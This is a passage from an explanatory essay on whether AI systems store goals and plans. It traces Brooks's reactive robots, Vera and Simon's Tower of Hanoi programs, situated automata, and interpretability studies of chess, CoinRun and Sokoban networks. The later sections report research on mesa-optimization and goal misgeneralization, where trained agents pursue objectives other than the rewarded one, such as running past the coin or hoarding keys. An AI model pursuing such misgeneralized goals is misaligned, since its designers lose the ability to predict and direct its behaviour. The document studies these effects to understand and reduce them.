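Some people suspected that Brooks privately accepted the need for a reasoning system and was overstating his case to win converts. In *Intelligence without reason* he denies this and says that his approach can be extended to human intelligence, though he calls this an empirical question. He expected thought to emerge as robots dealt with more complicated worlds, so he did not add a reasoning system. *Building Brains for Bodies* (Brooks and Stein, 1994) describes a project to build a robot with vision, hearing and hands that would learn to "think" by building on its bodily experiences. The title of a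 later article, *From earwigs to humans* (Brooks, 1997), echoes Kirsh's.

### Toto's distributed map

Brooks's best answer to Kirsh was a robot called Toto, which Maja Matarić built in Brooks's laboratory. Toto could go to places beyond the range of its sensors, one of the things Kirsh said a robot could not do with perception alone.

Toto's lower layers followed walls and avoided collisions. Another layer detected landmarks such as walls, corridors and patches of clutter. Whenever it detected a new one, an unused group of finite state machines became the node for that landmark and formed links with the nodes for neighboring landmarks. Together, the nodes formed a map in which each part did its own computing. They tracked the robot's position by comparing what it detected with what they had predicted.

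A person could choose a destination with buttons on the robot. This excited the node for that landmark, and the excitation spread from node to node, adding up the length of the path as it went. Each node used these totals to select the next landmark, so no part of the robot held the whole route. Suppose Toto is at landmark A and the destination is D. The path through B is 4 meters and then 6, while the path through C is 3 meters and then 9. Excitation reaches A from B with a total of 10 and from C with a total of 12, so A's node selects B. If Toto ends up at C instead, the node there has already selected D as the next landmark.

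In *Intelligence without reason*, Brooks writes that systems of this kind can have expectations, plans and goals without central, symbolic or manipulable representations. He adds that Toto could have several active goals at once and would head for the nearest.

This was a considerable concession, even though Brooks presented it as a demonstration of what his approach could do. Toto had a world model, since its nodes predicted which landmark would come next. It also had a stored objective, if the test is whether what counts as success can be changed, because pressing another button sent it somewhere else without any rewiring. While seeking a landmark, it took whichever direction had the shortest estimated path, much like a taxi that recalculates its route at every junction, and to that extent it was a small maximizer.

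Brooks's denial was reduced to a claim about form, that goals and maps need no central store or symbols. This matters much more to someone designing a robot than to someone worried about what a machine will pursue, because a goal spread over many parts of a network can direct behavior as effectively as one stored in a single place, though it may be harder to find. Toto also supports part of Kirsh's case, since it needed an internal representation of places it could not perceive. A related theorem from 2025 concerns general agents and world models.

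### Planners above reflexes

Gat (1998) recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that subsumption "touched off a firestorm of interest" in autonomous robots. But people had to design each behavior by hand. By 1991 Brooks's robots had learned to build maps, calibrate sensors and coordinate existing behaviors, but not to acquire new ones. An attempt to produce new behaviors by simulated evolution had failed. Brooks also listed combining more than a dozen behaviors as an unsolved problem.

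Many roboticists kept the reactive behaviors and added a planner to direct them. At Edinburgh, Chris Malcolm and Tim Smithers used a conventional planner to work out how to assemble an object and a behavior-based system to carry out each step. The behavior-based system could handle small misalignments and similar problems, so the planner did not have to account for them. Agre and Chapman had objected to plans that specify everything for a simple mechanism, and this kind of hybrid partly meets their objection by using a more capable mechanism to carry out the plan.

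Brooks argued that the reactive part of a hybrid system improved performance somewhat but only postponed the point at which the planner's limitations would show. He may have been right about the planners of 1991, which depended on hand-written descriptions of the world, but his objection does not show that a better planner would fail in the same way.

The best-known commercial descendant of the approach is the robot vacuum cleaner. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, began selling the Roomba in 2002. Early models had no map of the house and cleaned by combining simple behaviors such as spiraling, following walls and turning away after a bump. These behaviors were enough to cover a floor, but a robot needs some way to represent rooms before its owner can send it to clean a particular one, such as the kitchen. Later models therefore build maps, a change similar to the step from Herbert to Toto.

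Current research robots take much broader orders. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines a generalist robot as one that receives a task instruction, for example in ordinary language, along with sensor input. It describes two main designs. In a hierarchical design, a high-level planner reasons about what the task means and what would be unacceptable, and lower-level controllers keep the movements physically feasible. In the other design, a vision-language-action model connects images and instructions to movements in one trained system, and training rather than a designer determines the intermediate representations. A related type, the world-action model, also learns to predict what the robot will observe after it acts. A robot cannot observe the results of an action before taking it, which limits how far it can follow Brooks's slogan that the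 world is its own best model.

Sinha and colleagues warn that mismatches in timing or representation between the layers of the hierarchical design can produce unsafe behavior that neither layer would produce alone. For example, a robot may plan correctly to pick up a bag of chips and then crush them with its grip. Allen's builders faced a similar problem. Its third layer coped with interference from the layers below by measuring how far the robot had actually moved, but measuring position would not reveal crushed chips.

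In both designs, the instruction serves as the kind of objective that Brooks had tried to do without. Someone can replace "clean the kitchen" with "fold the laundry" without changing the robot's machinery. But the instruction specifies much less than a utility function would. As Sinha and colleagues point out, a person who asks for a clean kitchen also expects the robot not to mix bleach with ammonia, but does not say so. Whether the robot meets that expectation depends on what the rest of the system has learned. Finding out whether a trained network stores a goal, and which one, takes experiments, because it has no labeled wire to trace like the one that carried the destination in Allen.

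## The Tower of Hanoi solved without a list of goals

Brooks's robots differed from earlier planning robots in so many ways that it is hard to tell what effect leaving out stored goals had. Vera and Simon's article against situated action offers a cleaner comparison between two programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi. One keeps a list of unfinished goals in memory, while the other keeps no list and works from the positions of the pieces. Only the program without the list can still solve the puzzle when somebody interferes.

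### Two programs for one puzzle

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, A, B and C, and a set of disks of different sizes. The disks start on A, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move them all to C, one at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. Three disks take at least seven moves.

Vera and Simon's recursive program breaks the task into smaller versions of itself. To get three disks from A to C, it must move the two smaller ones to B, the largest to C, and then the two smaller ones to C. Moving two disks is the same puzzle with one fewer disk, so the program splits that up too. It keeps its unachieved goals in a goal stack, a list in which it always works on the top item. Vera and Simon say the program can do this without seeing the disks, as long as it announces its moves and someone else makes them. This seems to conflict with their printed rules, which include tests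 of where the disks are. The trace below follows their description.

The perceptual program has no stack. Before each move it goes through a short routine:

1. Find the largest disk that is not yet on C, and set the goal of moving it to C.
2. If a smaller disk is in the way, either on top of that disk or on the peg it has to go to, replace the goal with a new one, which is to move the largest such disk to the remaining peg.
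3. Repeat step 2 until the disk named in the goal is free, then move it.

With the disks numbered from 1 (smallest) to 3, the two programs make the same moves.

| Move | Goals the perceptual program sets, each replacing the last | Goals left on the recursive program's stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disk 1 to C | 3 to C; 2 to B; 1 to C | 2 to B; 1 to B; 3 to C; 1 and 2 to C |
| 2. Disk 2 to B | 3 to C; 2 to B | 1 to B; 3 to C; 1 and 2 to C |
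| 3. Disk 1 to B | 3 to C; 1 to B | 3 to C; 1 and 2 to C |
| 4. Disk 3 to C | 3 to C | 1 and 2 to C |
| 5. Disk 1 to A | 2 to C; 1 to A | 2 to C; 1 to C |
| 6. Disk 2 to C | 2 to C | 1 to C |
| 7. Disk 1 to C | 1 to C | None |

The perceptual program repeats a lot of work. After the first move, it has no record that disk 2 was supposed to go to peg B, so it has to work this out again from the positions of the disks.

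### Somebody moves a disk

After the third move, disk 3 is alone on A, the other two are on B, and C is empty. Suppose somebody now moves disk 1 from B to C.

The next goal on the recursive program's stack is to move disk 3 to C, so the program outputs this move even though it is now illegal. If the person handling the disks skips it and makes the remaining moves as well as they can, disks 1 and 2 end up on C and disk 3 is still on A. The stack is then empty, so the program stops as if it had solved the puzzle.

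The perceptual program still finds that disk 3 is the largest disk not on C and that disk 1 is in the way. It moves disk 1 back to B and finishes in eight moves instead of seven. It does not detect the interference, because it uses only the current positions of the disks. It can therefore also stop halfway and resume later, or start with the disks spread over all three pegs.

The stack makes the recursive program fragile because each waiting goal depends on a prediction that the earlier moves will have left the disks in the right places. A program without the stack doesn't depend on these predictions, so removing stored structure can make a system reach the intended result more reliably.

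But the improvement comes from looking at the disks as well as from dropping the stack. A program that kept a stack but also checked the disks could detect the mismatch and build a new stack. Vera and Simon describe a similar system, Phoenix, which simulates fighting forest fires in Yellowstone National Park. Its bulldozers retreat from approaching flames by reflex. The planning component detects a retreat at its next routine status check, then works out new actions or selects another plan.

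Relying on what is visible fails when the relevant information is hidden. The psychologist Jill Larkin, whose work Vera and Simon report, wrote a program that used the same approach to solve the Tower of Hanoi and simple equations and to make coffee. She also studied 100 errors people made when making coffee and found that 70 occurred because the equipment hid something they needed to know, such as whether the pot was already full.

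People who practice the Tower of Hanoi tend to rely more on memory as they improve. Newcomers often use some version of the perceptual strategy, and later they begin to plan the movement of whole towers. Many also learn the pattern of which disk to move next, such as 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1 for three disks. An interruption can easily disrupt this pattern, but people presumably use it anyway because nobody normally tampers with the disks, and remembering is then quicker than working out each move.

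### The goal that remains

The perceptual program keeps no list of goals, but it does hold one current goal at a time, and its rules name the target peg. If someone changes the target from C to B, even in the middle of a game, the program builds the tower on B with no other change. It therefore passes the test for a stored objective that the robot vacuum cleaner with fixed rules failed. The objective can be replaced only within limits, because the rules assume that all the disks belong on one peg. Putting one disk on each peg would require rewriting the rules. The program is not a maximizer, because it never scores or compares outcomes.

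The perceptual program resembles the navigator from Truk, who can point to his island but cannot describe his course. In this case, the lack of a stored plan makes the program harder to divert. If a disk is misplaced, the recursive program fails, while the perceptual program undoes the interference and continues toward peg C. The absence of a stored plan therefore does not show that a machine will pursue its objective less persistently.

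### Are Pengi and Brooks's robots symbol systems?

Vera and Simon used the perceptual program to argue that conventional AI could already do what the advocates of situated action wanted. They found no formal definition of situated action in its literature, so they proposed their own criteria. A situated system should keep no plan or goal stack in memory, and its rules should respond to features of the outside world instead of an internal model. The perceptual program meets these criteria, but it is an ordinary set of rules operating on symbols.

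Vera and Simon then argued the converse, that the programs built as alternatives to symbolic AI were symbolic too. Like Pengi's deictic representations, "the largest disk not on the goal peg" can refer to different things at different times. Agre and Chapman had thought that this shifting reference distinguished Pengi from symbol systems. Vera and Simon answered that, by this reasoning, words like "this" and "she" would not be symbols either. They added that Pengi's markers must be internal representations, since nobody attaches them to the objects on the screen. They also counted the processed sonar readings in Brooks's robot Allen as symbols.

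Vera and Simon also doubted that these designs would extend to harder tasks. Before 1984, Chuck Thorpe and his colleagues had developed indoor robots that worked much like Brooks's, but these failed badly outdoors. Their next project, a self-driving vehicle called Navlab, combined fast reactions with planning. In one version, a neural network trained on a human driver's steering kept the vehicle on the road. When the vehicle had to choose a turn to reach its destination, another module overrode the network and used a map.

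The journal *Cognitive Science* published several replies in the same volume. Suchman defended her view of plans as resources. Her most concrete disagreement with Vera and Simon was about canoeing. Suchman had written that someone about to run rapids may plan a route, but in the rapids effectively abandons the plan and falls back on skill. Vera and Simon replied that anyone likely to need to abandon the plan would be foolish to attempt the rapids. In their view, a good plan is a strategy that includes ways of getting back to the route after avoiding a rock.

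In both accounts, the canoeist responds to the water and the plan has some use, but they differ over how much of the paddling the plan explains. Researchers could investigate that, for instance by comparing canoeists who have studied the rapids beforehand with equally skilled ones who have not. Vera and Simon's evidence is weaker than such a comparison would be. They cite stunt men, who often say that 99 percent of the work in a stunt is planning.

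Agre attacked the definition of a symbol. Michael Dawson's textbook chapter *Symbols and Situations*, on LibreTexts, quotes his complaint that "just about anything can seem 'symbolic' if you look at it right". In a later message to a mailing list, Agre called Simon brilliant but said debating him had been frustrating. He thought Vera and Simon had interpreted every departure from mentalism as behaviorism, when the work they were reviewing rejected both.

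Clancey similarly complained that the definition puts vending machines in the same category as cats and people. He also had an objection that does not depend on the word "symbol". The perceptual program is given the disks, the pegs and the legal moves, and it learns nothing as it solves the puzzle. People often have to work out what their problem is, and in doing so they learn to see the situation differently. Clancey also denied that situated action is a strategy that a person might or might not use. He thought someone who solves the puzzle from a memorized rule is just as situated as someone who studies the disks.

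If "situated" means that, Vera and Simon used criteria that test for something else. Their comparison of the two programs still holds, because it concerns what happens when a disk moves, whatever we call it.

The disagreement over whether Pengi and Allen use symbols was largely about words. Both sides could agree on every signal in Allen's wires and on what the robot would do next, and still disagree about whether the signals were symbols. LibreTexts reports an objection from Andrew Wells that in 1976 Simon and Allen Newell had treated universal computation, the ability to carry out any computation given enough memory and time, as a defining property of a physical symbol system. Brooks's robots lack this ability, so they meet the 1993 definition but not the 1976 one, and no experiment with the robots could show which definition is right.

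The choice of definition also does little to show whether a system has a stored objective. Vera and Simon count both the perceptual program and Pengi as symbol systems, though only the perceptual program stores an objective.

Other parts of the debate concerned factual questions, such as whether Brooks's design could extend to harder tasks and how much a plan explains about a canoeist's movements. Another factual dispute was over Clancey's claim that programs with fixed categories cannot match human learning, though this claim does not apply directly to programs that form their own categories from data.

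Slezak (1994), in *Situated Cognition*, thought that Vera and Simon had rebutted many of their critics' claims but missed an important one. He discussed the case of a dieter who, in Vera and Simon's version, was allowed three quarters of half a cup of cottage cheese. Instead of multiplying, the dieter measured out half a cup, spread it in a circle and cut away a quarter. The psychologist James Greeno had used the case to question whether such reasoning is symbolic. Slezak replied that the case showed only that the dieter did no conscious arithmetic, and left open what the brain was doing.

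Slezak thought Vera and Simon had missed a point about meaning. A word on a page means something to a reader, but a machine has no reader inside it to interpret its internal states, so we need another explanation of how those states can be about the world. He thought work on situated automata suggested one.

### Goals compiled into a circuit

Stanley Rosenschein developed the theory of situated automata in the 1980s, partly with Leslie Kaelbling. In this theory, a machine's internal state carries the information that something is true if it is true in every situation in which the machine could be in that state. For example, if a switch in a robot's gripper closes only when the gripper holds a parcel, the closed switch carries the information that the gripper holds one, even though the robot stores no sentence to that effect. Slezak quotes Rosenschein as explaining that such sentences belong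 to the designer's language, and that the designer uses them "only to express (to himself!)" what the machine's states mean.

Kaelbling and Rosenschein treated goals in a similar way. In the late 1980s, Kaelbling developed a language called Gapps, in which a designer writes a goal and rules for reducing it to simpler goals and eventually to actions. A compiler then turns these into a fixed set of conditions and actions that a circuit can carry out without representing the goal.

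A simple case shows how this works. A cart runs along a straight track. Parcels keep arriving at the left end and belong in a bin at the right end. The cart has three sensors: H is on when the gripper holds something, L when the cart is at the left end, and R when it is at the right end. The designer's goal is to deliver parcels, and the rules for reducing it are:

- To deliver a parcel: if the cart is holding one at the right end, open the gripper. If it is holding one anywhere else, get to the right end. If it is not holding one, get a parcel.
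- To get a parcel: if the cart is at the left end, close the gripper. Otherwise, get to the left end.
- To get to either end: drive toward it.

The compiler substitutes these rules into one another until only sensor readings and motor commands remain:

open gripper = H and R

drive right = H and not R

close gripper = not H and L

drive left = not H and not L

Exactly one of these lines is active at any time. If someone lifts the cart and sets it down elsewhere on the track, the circuit still gives the right command, much as the perceptual program still works after someone moves a disk. But nothing in the circuit represents delivering parcels, or even the bin. If someone moves the bin to the left end, the cart keeps dropping parcels at the right end until the designer changes the rules and recompiles them.

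Agre and Chapman had done something similar by hand when they wired Pengi, but using a compiler makes it easier to see what happened to the objective. The same compiler would accept the opposite goal, of taking parcels out of the bin and dumping them at the left end, if the designer supplied suitable rules. The objective can be as arbitrary as in STRIPS or an expected-utility maximizer, but the designer chooses it before the machine starts running. An engineer who found no goal in the finished circuit could not conclude that nobody had chosen one, or that the chosen goal was harmless.

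The circuit is much less capable of pursuing the goal than a planner would be. The designer worked out all its methods in advance, so it will never find another way to deliver a parcel or try to stop the person who is moving the bin. A machine that can devise new methods needs something this circuit lacks, which may or may not be an explicit statement of the goal.

### Maes's agents with goals

Pattie Maes took a different approach in *Situated agents can have goals* (1990). She wanted agents that respond quickly to their surroundings, as reactive systems do, but whose goals can change while they run. Her design is a network of modules, each of which can perform one action and has preconditions and effects, like a STRIPS operator.

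The modules compete through a quantity called activation. A module receives activation from the current situation if its conditions are met, and from the agent's goals if its action would achieve one of them. Modules also pass activation to one another. If the parcel cart worked this way, the goal of having a parcel in the bin would activate the module for opening the gripper at the right end. If the cart had no parcel, that module could not act, so it would pass activation back to the module for picking one up. A module acts once all its conditions are met and its activation passes a threshold. The process then continues from the new situation, and the network never writes out a sequence of steps.

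Maes's network therefore has stored objectives but no stored plan. Changing the goals changes which modules receive activation, without any rewiring. The designer can also adjust how much activation comes from the goals and how much from the situation. More activation from the goals keeps the agent closer to them, while more from the situation makes it readier to take opportunities as they arise. Finding a stored objective inside a system thus does not reveal how strongly it influences the system's behavior.

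## What trained game-playing networks contain

Dreyfus objected that Pengi learned nothing, because its builders had fixed its responses in advance. Most game-playing programs now learn their responses through training. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does, usually implemented as a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the network plays many games while an algorithm adjusts its connections to make rewarded behavior more likely. In supervised learning, the algorithm adjusts the connections until the network's outputs match a set of examples.

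After training, such a network can work much as Pengi did, with fixed connections turning each observation into an action. The network usually receives no reward while acting, and neither method requires it to store a goal.

Agre and Chapman knew what was in their circuit because they had wired it. People who train a network choose its layout and training but not the procedure it ends up following, so it could contain plans or goals that nobody put there. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network or test it in situations its training did not include.

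### Optimized for something, or optimizing

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguished what a system was optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

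Training is also a search through possible networks, so Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer. If it produces a network that itself searches, that network is a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". The base objective is what the training rewards, and is a kind of design objective. The mesa-objective is a stored objective that guides the network's own search, and it can differ from the base objective. If every door in the training mazes is red, a network that searches for routes to red things will score as well as one that searches for routes to doors, but it will score worse if the doors are later painted blue.

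A system can store an objective without being an optimizer in this sense. Vera and Simon's perceptual program for the Tower of Hanoi stores its target peg but follows a fixed routine and never compares alternatives.

Why would training produce a network that searches? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose that training can supply P bits in total, that the agent will face N situations that each need a completely different policy, and that the network does x bits of searching whenever it acts. If it takes f(x) bits of training to build that ability, then

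optimization per situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

If each bit of internal search requires 100 bits of training, then with 10 situations, adding a bit of search gains 1 bit per situation and loses 100/10 = 10, so tuning the responses directly works better. With 1,000 situations, the gain is still 1 bit per situation but the loss is only 0.1, so search works better.

This resembles Ginsberg's argument against universal plans and has the same weakness, since many situations don't need different policies, as Chapman's Blockhead showed. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable assumptions. They also guess that a network that learned to play chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a search of its own.

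### Chess without search

Strong chess engines such as Stockfish examine enormous numbers of continuations before each move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play without this search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position to estimate the chance of winning after it. They then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters on the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program makes the move with the highest estimate.

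The largest network reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. It had not memorized the answers, since nearly every game soon reaches positions no one has played before. It did less well against other programs. The table gives results from a tournament among programs, whose ratings use a different scale from those for games against people. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that learned by playing against itself.

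| Player | Searches while playing | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, using only its estimates of who will win | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search adds 440 points to Leela's rating, so the version with search should score about nine points in ten games against the version without it. But a network can still play very well without search.

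This program plays without search, but it is still a maximizer, because it scores every move by its expected result and plays the best one. It looks no further than its own next move. If the last step chose the lowest score instead of the highest, the program would play to lose, with no retraining. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that only predicts the move Stockfish would choose. That version is closer to Pengi, because it has no score to reverse. In a comparison of small networks, it solved 65.7 percent of a set of puzzles, against 83.3 percent for the version that scores moves, but much of the gap seems to arise because the scoring version had about 29 times as much data.

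The lack of a plan shows most clearly when the program is winning. Stockfish's estimates are 100 percent for any forced checkmate, so the network rates a mate in three moves and a mate in five alike. Because it has no record of which one it began, it can switch back and forth between them until the game is drawn or it makes a mistake and loses. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose among the network's top moves whenever the top five all scored above 99 percent. The rating of 2895 therefore includes some help from an engine that searches ahead to finish won games.

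A great deal of search also went into the training. The estimates would have taken a single Stockfish process 8,864 days.

Ruoss and colleagues did not establish whether their network had learned some search of its own, as Hubinger and colleagues would have guessed. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined Leela's network with its external search switched off. They found that in tactical positions the network represents moves that it would make later, and that these representations affect its current move. They did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, which they would call search.

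Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that each layer of the network favored and found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right answer but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions. In 97 percent of them, the network's estimate of its chances of winning was also higher after the correct move than after the one it chose. When Sandmann and colleagues counteracted a preference for safe moves in the late layers, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles. So a network can contain both look-ahead and a score for outcomes and still choose its move on other grounds. Someone who assumed that the network maximized this score would have failed to predict its move in nearly all these positions.

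Later networks play better without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) describes a network that finds a famous long king walk from one of Nigel Short's games. The paper calls this long-term planning, but the network could have found the move either by planning the walk or by recognizing a type of position in which such walks work. The top engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 computer-chess ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela.

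### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on many levels and rewarded it only for getting the coin. In all these levels the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

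They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent in new circumstances keeps its skills but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. It differs from ordinary incompetence, in which the agent would fall into a pit, and from a badly chosen reward, since the designers did want the agent to get the coin. Nothing in the training levels required the agent to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, and running right is probably easier to learn than seeking the coin. An agent that sought the reward itself, as some language models may, would have gone for the coin if it knew where the reward came from.

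The designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but of the two networks used in training, the critic learned to value the end wall and the actor learned to run right. The critic estimates how much reward lies ahead, and training uses its estimates to adjust the actor, which controls the player. The critic's estimates were high at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the player was just left of the wall, but in all 114 cases in which the actor reached the wall, it went through and kept running right.

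The actor did not use the critic's score as it played, and the experiments don't show any other goal stored in it. Langosco and colleagues say that they have not demonstrated mesa-optimization. "It wants to go right" is an ascribed objective, but it is useful because it correctly predicted what would happen at the permeable wall, while "it wants to reach the wall" predicted the wrong behavior.

They also proposed a way to decide when ascribing a goal is justified. Their method compares how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing one of many possible rewards with how probable it would be under one of many fixed rules. In a small grid world, a path that led efficiently to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while a path on which the agent got stuck after the starting point moved had a probability of about 0.07. The method meets the demand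 that claims about objectives be falsifiable, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

In another of their experiments, an agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key made sense. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Judging by its behavior, it treated collecting keys as if it were a final goal rather than a means of opening chests.

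Misgeneralization of this kind can be easy to reduce once someone knows which two things coincided in training. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the CoinRun training levels reduced it greatly. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

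More recent work looks for remedies that don't depend on spotting the confusion beforehand. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for a high average score, the usual aim, with training to minimize the worst expected shortfall from the best possible score. Its analysis shows that an agent that approximately achieves the first aim can still have a misgeneralized goal, while one that achieves the second cannot. In tests, existing methods for the second aim were more robust, though they did not always achieve it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a toy world to study how to predict which goal an agent will pursue after training on one goal and then another, since developers also train current AI systems in several stages.

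### Plans inside a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid of walls until each is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that played the game very well without a built-in planner or world model. It goes through several rounds of computation before each move, and it solved more puzzles when given extra time at the start. That looked like planning, but a large collection of learned habits might also have produced it.

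Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count such a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained a network of this type on boards with four boxes. They then searched its internal activity for the direction from which the player would next step onto each square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. They did this with probes, very simple classifiers that were each given the 32 numbers one layer of the network holds for a square. The probes predicted both directions far better than similar probes given the board itself.

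Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. If a route turned out to be blocked, the network replaced it with another. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, the routes became more accurate with each round of computation.

The strongest evidence comes from altering the plans. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network would normally take, and a long one. They then changed the network's internal activity so that it represented "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made changes of similar size using random probes.

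| Layer changed | Player's route: real probe | Player's route: random | Box's route: real probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Agre complained that AI researchers could call any orderly behavior a plan. In these experiments the word has a much narrower meaning. A plan is something inside the network that researchers can identify and change, and changing it alters the network's behavior in the way they expected. Unlike the Tower of Hanoi program with the goal stack, the network keeps revising its routes instead of following a plan blindly, even when walls appear or disappear during play.

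*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) explains much of the mechanism in another network of the same type. Particular parts of the network hold arrows for "push right", "push down" and so on. Its connections extend each arrow to the square where the move would lead, which amounts to a partial world model. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along the route and erases it. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. After Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the connections that extend routes, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 board.

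Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found a mesa-optimizer whose learned value differs from the training reward. The reward included a penalty of 0.1 for every step, but the strengths of the arrows don't reflect a route's length. The network tends to take short routes only because they connect to a target sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

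The network clearly searches, but it is less clear whether it explicitly represents an objective, as Hubinger and colleagues require. If someone moves a target, the network plans a route to the new place, much as Blockhead copied whatever stack it saw. But if success now meant getting the boxes off the targets, the network would presumably keep pushing them on, because its connections start routes at the targets. Training has therefore brought back a planner, but one without the separate input for an objective that STRIPS had.

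How widely this happens is uncertain. This kind of search suits a network whose internal layout matches the grid and which computes repeatedly before acting. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### A theorem about general agents

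Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that capable agents of a certain kind must contain a world model, something that studies of individual networks can't show. They presented the result as an answer to Brooks's claim that the world is its own best model.

The theorem concerns a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always observes the current state and has at least two actions, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent receives a goal as input, which is either a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times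 the best possible chance. With δ = 0.5, for example, it must succeed at least half as often as a perfect agent.

If P is the true probability that some action leads to some state, then anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.25 when n = 11 and 0.08 when n = 101. An agent that can handle long enough goals must therefore contain accurate information about its world, even if it often fails.

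The proof works by offering the agent bets. For example, suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens with probability 0.8. Its goal is to turn left and then have the door open at most r times in ten pushes, or to turn right and then have it open more than r times. When r is 7, the door will probably open more than r times, so a perfect agent turns right. When r is 8, it probably won't, so the agent turns left. Someone who sees only where the agent switches can infer that the door opens with a probability between about 0.74 and 0.84. More pushes narrow the range. An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly different point, which adds to the error.

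Richens and colleagues also tested a version of this on agents in a random 20-state world. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Richens and colleagues proved the opposite for agents that look only one step ahead. If an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next action, nobody can recover any information about the probabilities from its choices. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. This fits the simplest reactive systems, including the robot vacuum cleaner with fixed rules, which can do its job perfectly without a world model.

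*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to worlds they can only partly observe. For agents that randomize, δ must be below 0.5 and the recovered model is less accurate. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

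If human intelligence includes competence at a wide range of long tasks, the theorem contradicts Brooks's more ambitious claim, that his approach would eventually extend to human intelligence without a model of the world. The theorem is consistent with his robots, and doesn't apply to Herbert, which had only one task. It also doesn't require the central, symbolic model that Brooks most disliked, since a map spread over many small machines, like Toto's, would be enough.

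Richens and colleagues point out that they prove a world model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent that only looked up the right action for every goal and every history in an impossibly large table would satisfy the theorem too. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people now use "world model" for anything from a predictor of an action's effects to a video generator, so the theorem's precise sense of the term matters.

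### When planning and models return

The theorem does not cover Sokoban, because it assumes that the agent can always get back to an earlier state, and a box stuck in a corner cannot be moved out. The two results therefore point to different reasons why planning or models might return. The theorem concerns agents with many goals, whereas the Sokoban network had only one goal but could make moves that ruined the game much later. Kirsh thought perception alone could not handle this kind of trap.

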